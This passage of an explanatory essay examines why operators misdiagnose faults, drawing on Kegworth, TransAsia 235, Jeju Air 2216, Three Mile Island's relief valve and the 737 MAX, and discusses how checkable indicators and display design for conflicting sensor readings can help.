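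A first explanation also affects where people look next, as does the display. Atoyan, Robert and Duquet (2011), in *Uncertainties in complex dynamic environments*, cite research showing that people may rely on a less important cue because it stands out more. At Kegworth, the flight deck shuddered and filled with smoke, while the vibration reading was a short bar of light on one of the smaller dials.

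### TransAsia Airways Flight 235, 2015

On 4 February 2015, an ATR 72-600, a twin-propeller airliner, took off from Taipei's Songshan airport with 58 people on board. An automatic system feathered the right engine's propeller, and the crew then shut down the left engine. Feathering turns a propeller's blades edge-on to the air, which reduces drag when an engine has failed but also removes the thrust. Both engines had been working, as the title of Fear of Landing's *Losing Two Functional Engines* (2016) indicates. According to FlightGlobal, Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council found that an intermittent fault in the right engine's autofeather unit may have set off these events.

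The cockpit display showed a flame-out message for engine 2, on the right. The message identified the correct engine, although it misidentified the fault. The captain, who was flying, nevertheless reduced power on the left engine, the only one still producing thrust. He shut it down 46 seconds after the right propeller feathered, according to AINonline's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015).

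His reasons for choosing the left engine are harder to establish than those of the British Midland crew at Kegworth, because all three pilots on the flight deck died. The British Midland crew were misled when their first action seemed to help. His first action, reducing the left engine's power, took away the aircraft's remaining thrust and made its performance worse. But a pilot who believed that the left engine was failing would have expected worse performance anyway.

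Bainbridge (1983) describes a similar problem for operators who take over manually after a long period of monitoring an automated process. When the process responds badly, they find it hard to tell whether the system is faulty or they have misjudged their own control action. They can check by undoing the last action and seeing what changes, but an aircraft that has just taken off has little height in which to try this.

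The South China Morning Post reported that eight seconds before the aircraft crashed into the Keelung River, the captain said he had "pulled back the wrong side throttle". The crash killed 43 people. The captain had failed a simulator check the year before because he didn't know enough about engine flame-outs. According to the Gulf Times, the final report also found "continued difficulties" with emergencies in his training. The aviation site Code7700 adds that the pilot in the other seat, also a captain, could have been more assertive.

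### Jeju Air Flight 2216, 2024

Investigators have not yet published their final findings on a more recent engine shutdown. On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 flew into a flock of birds as it approached Muan airport in South Korea. It landed with its wheels up, overran the runway and struck a concrete structure that held navigation equipment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. *Пассажирский самолет столкнулся с птицами при посадке*, a Kazakh news report from Мой ГОРОД, puts the shutdown of the left engine at 8:58:45, 34 seconds after the pilots discussed the birds. The flight recorders stopped five seconds later, so they hold no data from the last four minutes of the flight.

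In July 2025, Korean investigators told families of the Muan airport crash victims that the pilots appeared to have shut down the left engine, although the right was more badly damaged. The families objected that this shifted blame to the pilots and played down the government's responsibility for the concrete structure, according to the Seoul newspaper reporter 권 (2026) in *무안공항 참사, 조종사 ‘큰 실수’ 있었다” NYT 주장…논란 예상*.

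The same article summarises a New York Times investigation of May 2026, which also concluded that the crew may have chosen the wrong engine. The recorders show that the pilots moved the left engine's lever to cut off its fuel and pulled its fire switch, but video from the ground shows worse trouble in the right engine. The aircraft lost all electrical power just after the pilots pulled the left fire switch, which suggests that the left engine had been supplying the remaining power. This is not conclusive, because a generator can stop supplying power while its engine still produces thrust. The birds had damaged both engines, so "wrong engine" here means the less damaged one.

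The New York Times consulted pilots and modelled what the Jeju Air crew probably saw. According to Newsbomb's Greek summary, *Έρευνα Νew York Times*, the model shows an engine vibration reading, apparently the right engine's, reaching its maximum and being highlighted by a white box. After Kegworth, the British Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *BMI recommendations* called for a similar feature on each vibration indicator, to draw attention to it at maximum vibration. If the model is right, the Jeju Air crew had a more conspicuous display than the Kegworth crew and may still have chosen the wrong engine. But the model is a newspaper's reconstruction, not a record of the actual display.

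The choice of engine cannot explain the whole disaster. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the Times that those on board would probably have survived if the concrete barrier had not been there. In August 2026 police sought the indictment of seven transport ministry officials, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026).

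On 18 November 2026 the government said investigators would explain their factual report to the families before the end of the year in order to finalise it, according to SBS's *제주항공 참사 조사 결과 연내 보고…한 총리 "유족과 소통*. The latest account found is 프레시안's *무안공항 참사 유가족 "책임 다하지 않는 정부는 기념할 자격 없다*, from 30 November. At that point the final findings were due by June 2027, prosecutors were waiting for them, and nobody had been indicted. The families were boycotting the government's memorial ceremony. They wanted investigators to examine bird control, aircraft defects, pilot error and the role of the authorities, and to publish the results.

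### Absent, hard to see or explained away

These accidents, and those in the earlier sections, show three reasons why operators may not correct a mistake before acting on it: the evidence may be absent, it may be present but hard to see, or they may see it and explain it away. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another.

When there is no evidence to tell two faults apart, as with the tank's leak and a fault in F1, the plant needs another measurement or a response that is safe in both cases. Sometimes people nearby have evidence that the operators lack. At Kegworth, people in the cabin saw flames that the pilots could not see. A camera could have shown the pilots the flames, or a rule could have required cabin crew to tell them which engine was burning.

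The Kegworth vibration reading and the CHECK GW message on Flight 888T were both shown but hard to see. In such cases, a better display can help by highlighting the abnormal value or placing it where the operator is already looking.

Enbridge's staff saw their alarms and explained them away, so a brighter alarm would have done little to help. At Three Mile Island, the relief-valve light gave operators an easy reason to dismiss signs that the valve was open. Operators in this position need a quick way to test their explanation and an accurate record of how often the alarm has been right. It also helps if they ask a colleague for a diagnosis before mentioning their own.

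Investigators can't always tell afterwards which of the three was at work. On TransAsia 235 the evidence was on the display, but nobody knows whether the captain read the message and misapplied it or never took it in. A recording of his eye movements would have helped only partly. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data* (2023) lists many factors besides attention that contribute to such events, including ineffective alerts, poor crew coordination and poor understanding of the automation. A rule that both pilots must confirm the engine before either touches a lever would cover both possibilities, if the crew follows it under stress.

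### Was it simply operator error?

Investigators named the crew's actions as the cause at Kegworth and as the main cause on TransAsia 235. This is fair as a description. The British Midland pilots at Kegworth were trained to evaluate all the indications and identify the problem before acting, but they throttled back an engine within about 20 seconds.

Calling the Kegworth accident "simply operator error" is a stronger claim than saying the crew made a mistake, because it implies that another competent crew would have got it right with the same display. If the display made the error likely, the same crew would have done better with a different one. Nobody tested either claim, but the investigators surveyed 120 British pilots who had flown with the new engine display, which had replaced mechanical pointers with short bars of light around the edge of each dial.

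Most of the pilots surveyed thought the engine display showed readings clearly, but about half said it was not effective in drawing attention to rapid changes. That was the view of 64 per cent of British Midland's pilots and 39 per cent of the others. British Midland's pilots had an obvious reason to blame the display, since two of their colleagues had just crashed an aircraft fitted with it, so the 39 per cent is the better figure. It is still high for an instrument meant partly to reveal a failing engine.

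The crew also had little chance to learn the display. They had taken a one-day course on the new version of the aircraft, and the airline had no simulator fitted with the new instruments. The commander had flown this version for 23 hours and the first officer for 53. The investigators criticised the crew's haste but also recommended that line pilots help evaluate new instrument displays before certification.

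The display at Kegworth probably made the error more likely, but the error was not inevitable. The left engine's vibration reading stayed at its maximum for about three minutes, and a crew that waited and compared the two engines could have noticed the reading. A highlighted gauge or another half-minute of looking might have been enough for them to notice it.

The display is much harder to blame for TransAsia 235, where a message identified the correct side. *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (AINonline, 2016) says the final report blamed the airline's management and flight operations and weak oversight by the regulator, as well as pilot error. The airline had the captain's training record and still let him fly, which a clearer engine display would not have prevented.

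## What makes an indicator checkable?

An indicator is checkable if the operator can test it against independent evidence in the time available. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island is the standard example of an indicator that was not checkable. Operators believed for more than two hours that the valve had closed because of the light. Other instruments contradicted the light, but the operators misread some and explained others away.

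### The valve and its light

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) puts the water at 500 to 600°F. The pressure came from the pressurizer, a tank of water with a cushion of steam on top. Heating or cooling the water in this tank raised or lowered the pressure in the whole system. Operators also used the tank's water level to judge how much water the system held.

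*Account of the Accident*, by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, describes how the accident began. At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped, so the generators no longer drew enough heat from the reactor's water. The water expanded, and the pressure rose from 2,155 to 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi). The relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as it should, and eight seconds into the accident the reactor shut itself down. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. Steam and water escaped through a drain pipe for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

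The control-room light showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. The operators assumed that the valve had shut.

Cutting the power to an electrically operated relief valve is only the first step in closing it. *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (Hartman, 1980) describes how one model works. An electromagnet opens a small pilot valve, which releases steam from a chamber behind the main disc, and the disc lifts. When the power goes off, the pilot valve closes, and steam builds up in the chamber again and pushes the disc back onto its seat. If the pilot valve jams or the disc sticks, the main valve may still be open with the power off, but a light wired to the power supply looks the same as it would if the valve had closed.

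According to the President's Commission, the plant had installed the light after the relief valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier. The light monitored the right valve but showed its commanded state, meaning what the valve was told to do. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, which did not inform its customers. An operator who knew about those failures would have had less reason to trust the light.

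### Why other readings did not correct it

When a vessel leaks, its pressure and water level normally both fall. At Three Mile Island the pressure fell, but the level in the pressurizer rose. At first a pump was adding water faster than the valve let it out. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the reactor's water warmed and expanded. After about five and a half minutes, the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed liquid up into the pressurizer.

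Operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would be much harder to control without the steam cushion. So when two emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons a minute, the rising level alarmed them. About two and a half minutes later, the operator Edward Frederick shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then also began draining water from the system.

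The stuck valve and this drain line together let out about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. The emergency pumps could have replaced three times that much at full flow, but they couldn't keep up at the reduced rate. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps running at full flow.

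The crew saw a pressurizer level that suggested too much water in the system and a pressure that suggested too little, and these two conditions call for opposite actions. Both readings were broadly right, so checking for a sensor fault would have found nothing. The mistake was to treat the pressurizer level as a measure of all the water in the system, which works only while the rest of the system is full of liquid.

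The combination of a high level and a low pressure was itself a strong clue. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent for technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and had never seen the two together. He told the inquiry that they had "always performed consistently". But the control room did not display how readings related to one another. The President's Commission notes that operators could see the temperature and pressure of the reactor's water, but nothing showed directly that the two together meant the water was turning to steam. Water at 600°F, for example, boils once the pressure drops below about 1,540 psi. An instrument could have compared temperature and pressure continuously and displayed the margin before boiling as a single number.

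The temperature of the drain pipe was closer to a direct test of the valve. One emergency procedure listed 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the relief valve was open, and another required operators to close a backup valve at 130°F. But the relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly, and the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered earlier readings just over 200°F. The recorded temperature reached 285°F during the accident, but Zewe recalled seeing about 230°F, which he attributed to heat left over from the valve's normal opening.

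Leftover heat was a sensible explanation at first, since hot steam had just gone through the pipe. It should have become less convincing over time, because a pipe cools once steam stops flowing. But the Commission found that the operators did not have adequate information about the temperatures to expect after the valve opened. Suppose they had known that the pipe falls below 200°F within 15 minutes of the valve closing. A reading of 230°F at 4:20 would then have ruled out leftover heat. Without such a figure, they didn't know when to reject that explanation.

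At 4:11 an alarm also signalled a high water level in the sump, the pit that collects water at the bottom of the containment building. There should have been no water there. Frederick confirmed on the computer that it was more than six feet deep. He could not tell how the water had got there, and it might be radioactive, so he recommended stopping the sump pumps to keep it inside the building. This was a reasonable precaution, but it did not explain where the water came from.

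More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. Operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them ran more than an hour behind. Craig Faust, one of the operators, said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

### The test that ended the leak

The operators could have tested the relief valve at any time by closing the block valve, the backup valve mentioned in the procedure. It was in the same line as the relief valve, and they could close it from the control room. If the relief valve had already shut, closing the block valve would have changed nothing. If the relief valve was still open, the leak would have stopped and the pressure would have started to recover. They could then have reopened the block valve if they needed the relief valve again.

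Shortly after 6:00, Babcock & Wilcox's site representative, Leland Rogers, asked on a conference call whether anyone had shut the block valve. The operators shut it at 6:22, and the pressure began to rise. The Commission could not establish whether Rogers's question prompted them to shut it. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try.

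By then the water had dropped below the top of the core. The crew did not restart the emergency pumps for almost another hour, and the metal cladding failed on around 90 per cent of the fuel rods.

Closing the block valve two hours earlier would have cost very little. Because of the light, nobody saw a reason to do it.

### The Commission's view of operator error

The President's Commission thought that "operator error" did not address the fundamental causes of the accident, although other investigations named it as the fundamental cause. The commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the crew had kept the emergency cooling on, and it called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. But it also pointed to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the industry's failure to pass on lessons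 from earlier incidents. It was convinced that, with all of these in place, an accident of this kind was bound to happen eventually.

The last point has better support than most such claims because another crew had already faced nearly the same situation. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because of the rising level. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the block valve was closed after about 20 minutes. A senior engineer at the supplier then urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it had sent none when Three Mile Island's valve stuck open thirteen months later.

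Two crews are a small sample, and they shared a reactor supplier and probably many habits. But one crew's poor judgement doesn't explain why the other made the same mistake. The control room was only part of the cause at Three Mile Island. The plant's procedure required operators to close the block valve when the drain pipe exceeded 130°F, and for weeks nobody had done so. The Commission attributed this to management.

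Even a correct light might not have led the operators to respond correctly. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but he missed two lights showing that a valve was closed on each of the lines they fed. Both lights were accurate. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Eight minutes passed before someone discovered that no water was reaching the steam generators. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

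### Measuring the valve itself

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. NRC's *Task II.D* applied this requirement to existing operating licences as well as new applications. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *three mile island incident summary 28 mar 79* calls the command-to-close signal an inadequate proxy for valve position. NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability* says that block valves also had to be able to close, so that operators could isolate a relief valve that stuck open.

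The rule calls for direct indication, a display driven by a measurement of the device's actual state. One way to get that measurement for a steam valve is to clamp a sensor to the outside of the pipe, where it can pick up the vibration caused by steam rushing through the open valve. Hartman tested this method on six types of valve from four manufacturers, using one sensor for low frequencies and another for ultrasound. He also took recordings at two nuclear plants to find out how much background noise to expect.

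Open valves produced signals 100 to 1,000 times stronger than closed ones. One valve was louder still, shaking the sensor at 88 g (88 times the acceleration due to gravity) at full pressure, compared with a background of 0.05 g at one of the plants. When its pressure fell by 75 per cent, the signal fell by only 30 per cent, so the sensor would still detect an open valve late in an accident. In one plant test, a valve failed to close completely and the instruments showed the leak immediately.

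Hartman also moved the sensors nine feet down the exhaust pipe and found that the low-frequency signal hardly weakened. On a plant with several valves close together, a low-frequency sensor could therefore respond to a neighbouring valve. The ultrasound signal fell by about 30 decibels, or roughly 32-fold, so it is better for identifying which valve is open. Two similar valves also differed by a factor of two in low-frequency noise, which Hartman could not fully explain. The signals are so large that this difference would seldom hide an open valve, but it makes the sensor a poor guide to how much steam is escaping.

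Plants can also measure the position of the valve stem or the temperature of the exhaust pipe. *Acoustic monitoring of BWR main steam safety relief valves* describes reactors that use both and have added acoustic sensors to detect leaks faster and more accurately. The three methods fail in different ways.

| Method | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Switch or sensor on the stem | Position of the moving part | The stem can be fully down while steam leaks past a worn seat |
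| Acoustic sensor | Noise of the flow | Another open valve nearby can produce a signal, and a dead sensor is silent |
| Temperature sensor on the exhaust pipe | Heat from escaped steam | The pipe stays hot after the valve shuts, or warm if the valve leaks slightly |

Combining methods is often necessary. Haynes, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, evaluated ways to monitor check valves, which let fluid pass in only one direction. No single method could track both leakage and the position of the internal parts.

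It is harder to establish how often position indicators are wrong. In 1985 NRC staff had a database of incident reports searched and judged that cases of an open valve showing as closed, or the reverse, were infrequent. But such a database can include only errors that somebody noticed. According to US Department of Energy guidance (DOE, 1993), faults in sensors, signal lines and displays can make position lights wrong, and some have gone undetected for a significant time. The true rate is therefore probably higher than the NRC's search suggested.

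In 2004 the owners of boiling-water reactors, a different design from Three Mile Island's, asked the NRC to relax the rule for the new indicators. The BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* reports poor experience with acoustic monitors and costly repairs. One plant spent $300,000 and 640 hours of labour replacing its monitors, and another spent more than $2.5 million on a different system.

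The owners had an interest in cutting these costs, but they also had a substantive argument. In their reactors, a stuck-open relief valve causes only a mild loss of pressure and discharges into a large pool of water. Operators respond to the pool's temperature, whichever valve is open, so the owners argued that a position indicator would not change what operators did. Whether an indicator would change operators' actions is a fair test of its value. An indicator at Three Mile Island would have passed this test, because knowing the valve's position would have given the crew reason to close the block valve and keep the pumps running.

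### Four requirements

An indicator should measure the equipment's actual state rather than the command sent to it, and ideally the part of that state that matters. At Three Mile Island, the loss of water mattered more than the position of the valve disc, so a flow measurement would have been more useful than a switch that showed the disc nearly closed.

**The operator needs an independent comparison.** A second display fed by the same signal doesn't provide one, because it will repeat any error in that signal. Even separate sensors can fail from the same cause, as the two frozen vanes did on Flight 888T. For a relief valve, an acoustic sensor and a pipe thermometer make a good pair, since a fault in one is unlikely to produce a matching error in the other. The operator also has to know what the comparison should show. The drain-pipe temperature was independent of the light, but it was little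 help to a crew who did not know how quickly the pipe should cool.

**The indicator's own failure should be visible.** If a dark lamp means that a valve is closed, a burnt-out bulb will make the operator think the valve is closed too. Many industrial sensors avoid this problem by sending a current of 4 milliamps for a reading of zero and 20 for full scale. A broken wire carries no current, so the control system can distinguish it from a true zero. An acoustic monitor can work similarly if it displays the plant's faint background noise, because complete silence then suggests that the sensor is dead.

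Slow deterioration is harder to see. Supply System, a utility that commented on the design criteria for valve monitors, pointed out that radiation and repeated heating could change how the monitors behave over time. It wanted built-in ways to check, test and recalibrate them.

**Operators must have time to make the check and act on the result before serious harm occurs.** The crew at Three Mile Island had almost two hours before the water dropped below the top of the core, and closing a block valve takes far less than that. The captain of TransAsia 235 had much less time and very little height, so a test that took a few minutes would have been useless on the aircraft, though it would have worked very well at the power station.

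An indicator that meets all four requirements gives the operator the means to check it, though people do not always use it.

### Closing the tank's valves

In the water tank from the earlier sections, the flow meters F1 and F2 agree, but the L1 level reading falls by 2 litres a minute. The operator can shut the inlet and outlet valves and read the instruments again. Both flows should be zero, so the operator can compare the meters with a known value.

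| Fault | F1 | F2 | L1 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank leaks | 0 | 0 | Falls by 2 a minute |
| F1 reads 2 too high | 2 | 0 | Steady |
| F2 reads 2 too low | 0 | −2 | Steady |
| L1 drifts downwards | 0 | 0 | Falls by 2 a minute |

This separates the leak from the two meter faults, which the normal readings could not do even with a second level sensor. It does not separate a leak from a drifting L1, because the L1 reading falls in both cases. To tell those two apart, the operator needs a second level measurement. A sight glass, a transparent tube on the side of the tank, would be a good choice because it works without electronics and takes seconds to read.

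The table assumes that each meter is wrong by a fixed amount. If F1 reads 25 per cent too high, it shows 10 when the true flow is 8 but correctly shows 0 when the flow is 0. The test would still rule out a leak, because the level holds, but it wouldn't show which meter was at fault. Many meters also cannot display a negative flow. An F2 fault would then leave both meters at 0 and the level steady, the same readings as a fault-free system with its valves shut. The operator might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

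How long the test takes depends on the size of the leak. If L1 can show a change of 5 litres, a leak of 2 litres a minute becomes visible after two and a half minutes, but one of 0.1 litres a minute takes 50 minutes. A tank with 300 litres to spare can lose 2 litres a minute for two and a half hours, so there is plenty of time to check for the larger leak. However, the plant downstream may not be able to go without water for that long.

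The bigger risk is that a valve hasn't really closed. Suppose the tank leaks 2 litres a minute and the inlet valve, shown as closed, still lets 2 litres a minute through. F1 reads 2, F2 reads 0 and the level holds steady. These are exactly the readings for a faulty F1. The operator adjusts F1 down by 2 and reopens the valves. F1 now shows 8 when the true inflow is 10, so the balance becomes

*r* = 8 − 10 − (−2) = 0.

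The residual has disappeared, but the tank is still leaking. A well-intentioned check has made the only warning sign vanish.

The operator therefore has to check the valves before trusting the test. DOE recommends using more than one technique where possible, such as physically inspecting the valves and checking the system's readings. It cautions that watching a valve close does not always show whether it has closed completely, that stem height is not a reliable guide, and that a mechanical pointer may be wrong after maintenance.

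For the tank, the operator could close a second, hand-operated valve on the inflow pipe. If F1 then drops to 0 and the level starts to fall, the first valve was leaking. If F1 stays at 2, the meter is probably wrong.

### Displaying how readings relate

Operators can't shut a plant's valves every time a reading looks odd. Ecological interface design (EID) is meant to make some checks continuous by displaying the physical relations that readings should obey. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) set out the theory in *Ecological Interface Design* and contrast it with the traditional approach of giving each sensor its own indicator, which leaves operators to work out the relations for themselves.

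For the tank, the display could draw the inflow as a horizontal bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their right-hand ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should hold. When more water comes in than goes out, the line slopes one way and the level should rise. With F1 and F2 both at 10 and L1 falling, the operator would see a vertical line beside a falling level and could tell that something was wrong. The operator would still have to find out which of the four explanations was true.

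The same idea would have helped in two of the accidents. At Texas City, a combined display of the flows into and out of the unit would have shown the tower filling up. At Three Mile Island, a plot of temperature against pressure, with a curve marking the boiling point, would have shown the reactor's water reaching it within six minutes.

These displays depend heavily on having enough sensors. Suppose the tank has no F2, so the software calculates the outflow from the other two readings. With 10 litres a minute coming in and the level falling by 2, it gets an outflow of 12 litres a minute. The displayed figures will always balance, because the software calculates the outflow to make them balance. If the tank is leaking, the displayed outflow will be too high, but nothing on the display will look wrong. The operator may then cut the outflow, leaving the plant downstream short of water.

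In *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, Reising (1999) tested this kind of dependence with a simulated pasteurising plant. Participants used either an ecological display or a conventional mimic display, a diagram of the plant with the measured values as numbers. The ecological display appeared to help with diagnosis when dedicated sensors supplied the data for the relations it showed. When the software derived those data from sensors elsewhere in the plant, the display still helped people notice faults and reason about them, but they identified the fault less accurately. Sensor failures did not appear to harm steady control with either display, and on average neither display was better.

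Removing sensors can impair fault diagnosis more with an ecological display than with a conventional one. In a direct comparison, people diagnosed faults best with an ecological display and a full set of instruments. With the minimum set, performance fell more sharply with the ecological display than with a conventional plant diagram and ended up slightly worse, although this final difference was not statistically significant. Operators of a plant with few sensors therefore have little reason to expect a new display alone to improve diagnosis.

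Noise seems to be much less of a problem. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the random error in selected sensors of DURESS III, a simulated heating and water-flow process. They compared an ecological display with one that gave each sensor its own indicator (St-Cyr, 2006, *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design*). People with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster at every level of noise. They also kept the process steadier, with fewer and shorter swings around the target.

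These results don't contradict Reising's, because St-Cyr and colleagues measured how well people controlled a process, whereas Reising found a weakness in diagnosing faults. Noise is also easier to cope with than a missing or biased sensor, because random errors tend to cancel out. If a flow meter's readings scatter by 1 litre a minute around the true value, the average of 25 independent readings scatters by only 0.2. But if the meter reads 2 litres a minute too high, the average of 25 readings is still 2 too high.

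A designer can reduce the risk by making calculated values look different from measured ones. On the tank without F2, the display could draw the outflow as a dashed bar to show that it is calculated. An operator who knows what the dashes mean will not take the balanced picture as proof that the tank is sound.

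## How should conflicting sensor readings be shown?

Suppose the tank from the earlier sections has three level sensors, with L1 reading 300 litres and L2 and L3 both reading 500. The designer can have the software vote silently, show a disagree alert (a message that the sensors differ, without identifying the wrong one), show all the raw values, name the suspect sensor, or withdraw the value and offer a fallback.

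| Option | What the screen shows | If L1 is wrong | If L2 and L3 are both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote silently | 500 | The level is right and nobody loses time | The level is wrong and nobody has a reason to check |
| Disagree alert | 500, LEVEL DISAGREE | The operator makes a check that changes nothing | The operator has a reason to check |
| Raw values | 300, 500, 500 | The operator probably trusts the pair, correctly | The operator probably trusts the pair, wrongly |
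| Name the suspect | 500, L1 FAIL | A technician replaces the faulty sensor | A technician replaces a working sensor |
| Withdraw the value | No level, USE SIGHT GLASS | The operator loses a good reading for a while | The operator avoids a bad reading |

Silent voting gives the best result if L1 is wrong and the worst if L2 and L3 have failed together. Withdrawing the value inconveniences the operator in both cases, but the operator never relies on a wrong level. Showing the raw values gives the operator the most information, but an operator who sees two readings of 500 and one of 300 will probably trust the two that agree, which are the same two the software would select.

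The choice also depends on what the operator can do next. If the sight glass is a minute's walk away, a disagree alert causes little trouble, because the operator can go and see which reading is right. A pilot can't check airspeed this way and may have only seconds to act.

### The case for resolving the conflict automatically

Most sensor conflicts come from a single faulty sensor, and voting handles those well. In the earlier example of three aircraft sensors, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given flight, and one failure in twenty has a common cause. In a million flights, one of the three would fail on its own about 2,850 times, and a common cause would make sensors fail together about 50 times. If every conflict set off an alert, crews would get about 57 alerts in which the vote was right for each one in which it was wrong.

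Those alerts take attention from other work. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US accident investigators (the NTSB) to the aviation regulator (the FAA), cites research on how pilots handle several alerts at once in an emergency. Competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental resources and narrow attention, so that responses come late or in the wrong order. In an aircraft with closely linked systems, one failure can set off many alerts because each connected system registers it separately. FAA researchers warned in 1996 that this made the primary failure hard to pick out.

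When many alerts go off at once, a disagree alert adds one more message. The NTSB recommended diagnostic tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action, which would have software do more of the prioritizing.

### The case for showing it

Software can reject the right sensor, as it did on the A321 near Pamplona, where two frozen sensors outvoted the one that worked. Several sensors can also fail from a common cause in ordinary service. On 11 June 2021, a Boeing 777 abandoned its take-off from Heathrow because all three airspeed systems were unreliable, according to BEA's *Serious incident to a Boeing 777 operated by British airways*. At around the same time, an Airbus A320 at Heathrow abandoned its take-off with two of its three airspeed probes blocked, and another returned to its stand with one blocked.

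Most of the probes on the first of those A320s gave wrong readings, but the crew stopped because the speeds differed. ATSB's *Unreliable airspeed indication and stall warning involving an Airbus A320* explains that the captain's and first officer's screens on an A320 normally take their speeds from separate air data units, so the pilots can compare them. If both screens had shown a single voted speed, the crew might have had nothing to compare.

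Silent voting also hides a loss of redundancy. After the software drops one of three sensors, it has no majority to rely on if the other two disagree, and nobody knows that the dropped sensor needs repair.

The A320 combines the options. If one of the three air data units develops a fault, or the flight control computers reject it, the system continues with the other two. If those two then disagree about airspeed or angle of attack, the crew sees the message NAV ADR DISAGREE. The software resolves a conflict when a majority of units agree and otherwise leaves it to the crew. This division is reasonable, but it gives no protection if the software has already rejected the only good unit.

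### A disagree alert that led to the wrong diagnosis

The NAV ADR DISAGREE alert can indicate either of two faults, and an A320 crew misidentified which one they had on 12 September 2015. Theirs was the airliner mentioned earlier, whose blocked drain holes let water collect in the airspeed probes. Several alerts appeared together as it climbed through about 8,500 feet after leaving Perth, Western Australia.

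The A320's message area holds only seven lines. Airbus had ranked engine alerts above air data alerts of the same severity, so engine messages pushed NAV ADR DISAGREE off the screen. None of the engine messages needed immediate action, but by the time the busy crew had cleared them and turned to the disagree alert, all three airspeeds matched again.

The procedure for the alert had the crew first compare the three airspeeds. If they differed, the problem was airspeed; if they matched, it was angle of attack, and the crew should expect false stall warnings. The speeds now matched, so the crew concluded that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, and they dismissed a stall warning that sounded for six seconds during the approach. The ATSB found that the angle-of-attack data were sound and the warning was real. The aircraft landed safely.

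The crew's comparison works only while the fault is present. The software had already compared the readings to raise the alert, so the display could have kept the result, for example as "AIRSPEED DISAGREED, 5 MINUTES AGO". Airbus instead planned to rank the alert above the related engine messages and remove the remark about false stall warnings. The higher rank should lead crews to compare the readings sooner, but a disagreement lasting only a few seconds could still end before they do.

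### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has only two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, so its computers cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. The left sensor gave false readings in two accidents. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

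The NTSB cites angle-of-attack readings from the preliminary accident reports. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout. On the Ethiopian flight, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59.2 degrees above the right. Several systems used the false angle, and each produced its own symptom.

| What the crew noticed | How the left sensor caused it | What it suggests on its own |
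|---|---|---|
| The stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's control column | The false angle was above the limit for a stall warning | The aircraft is about to stall |
| IAS DISAGREE (indicated airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE (altitude) | The computers use the angle to correct air-pressure measurements, so the left-hand speed and altitude came out too low | A fault in the airspeed or altitude system |
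| Repeated nose-down trim | Software called MCAS acted on the false angle | A runaway stabiliser |

Boeing had added MCAS to improve handling, because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. It acted when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the reading from either sensor alone exceeded a threshold. MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, for about ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one. The pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

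The symptoms called for opposite actions, since a pilot lowers the nose if they believe a stall warning but has to raise it if the aircraft is trimming itself nose-down. Each pair of readings also looked like a separate conflict, although one sensor had caused them all. The first officer of the Lion Air flight asked a controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. He was sensibly looking for independent evidence, but a controller's display normally shows the altitude sent by the aircraft's own transponder. The crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, then failed to counter the last few fully.

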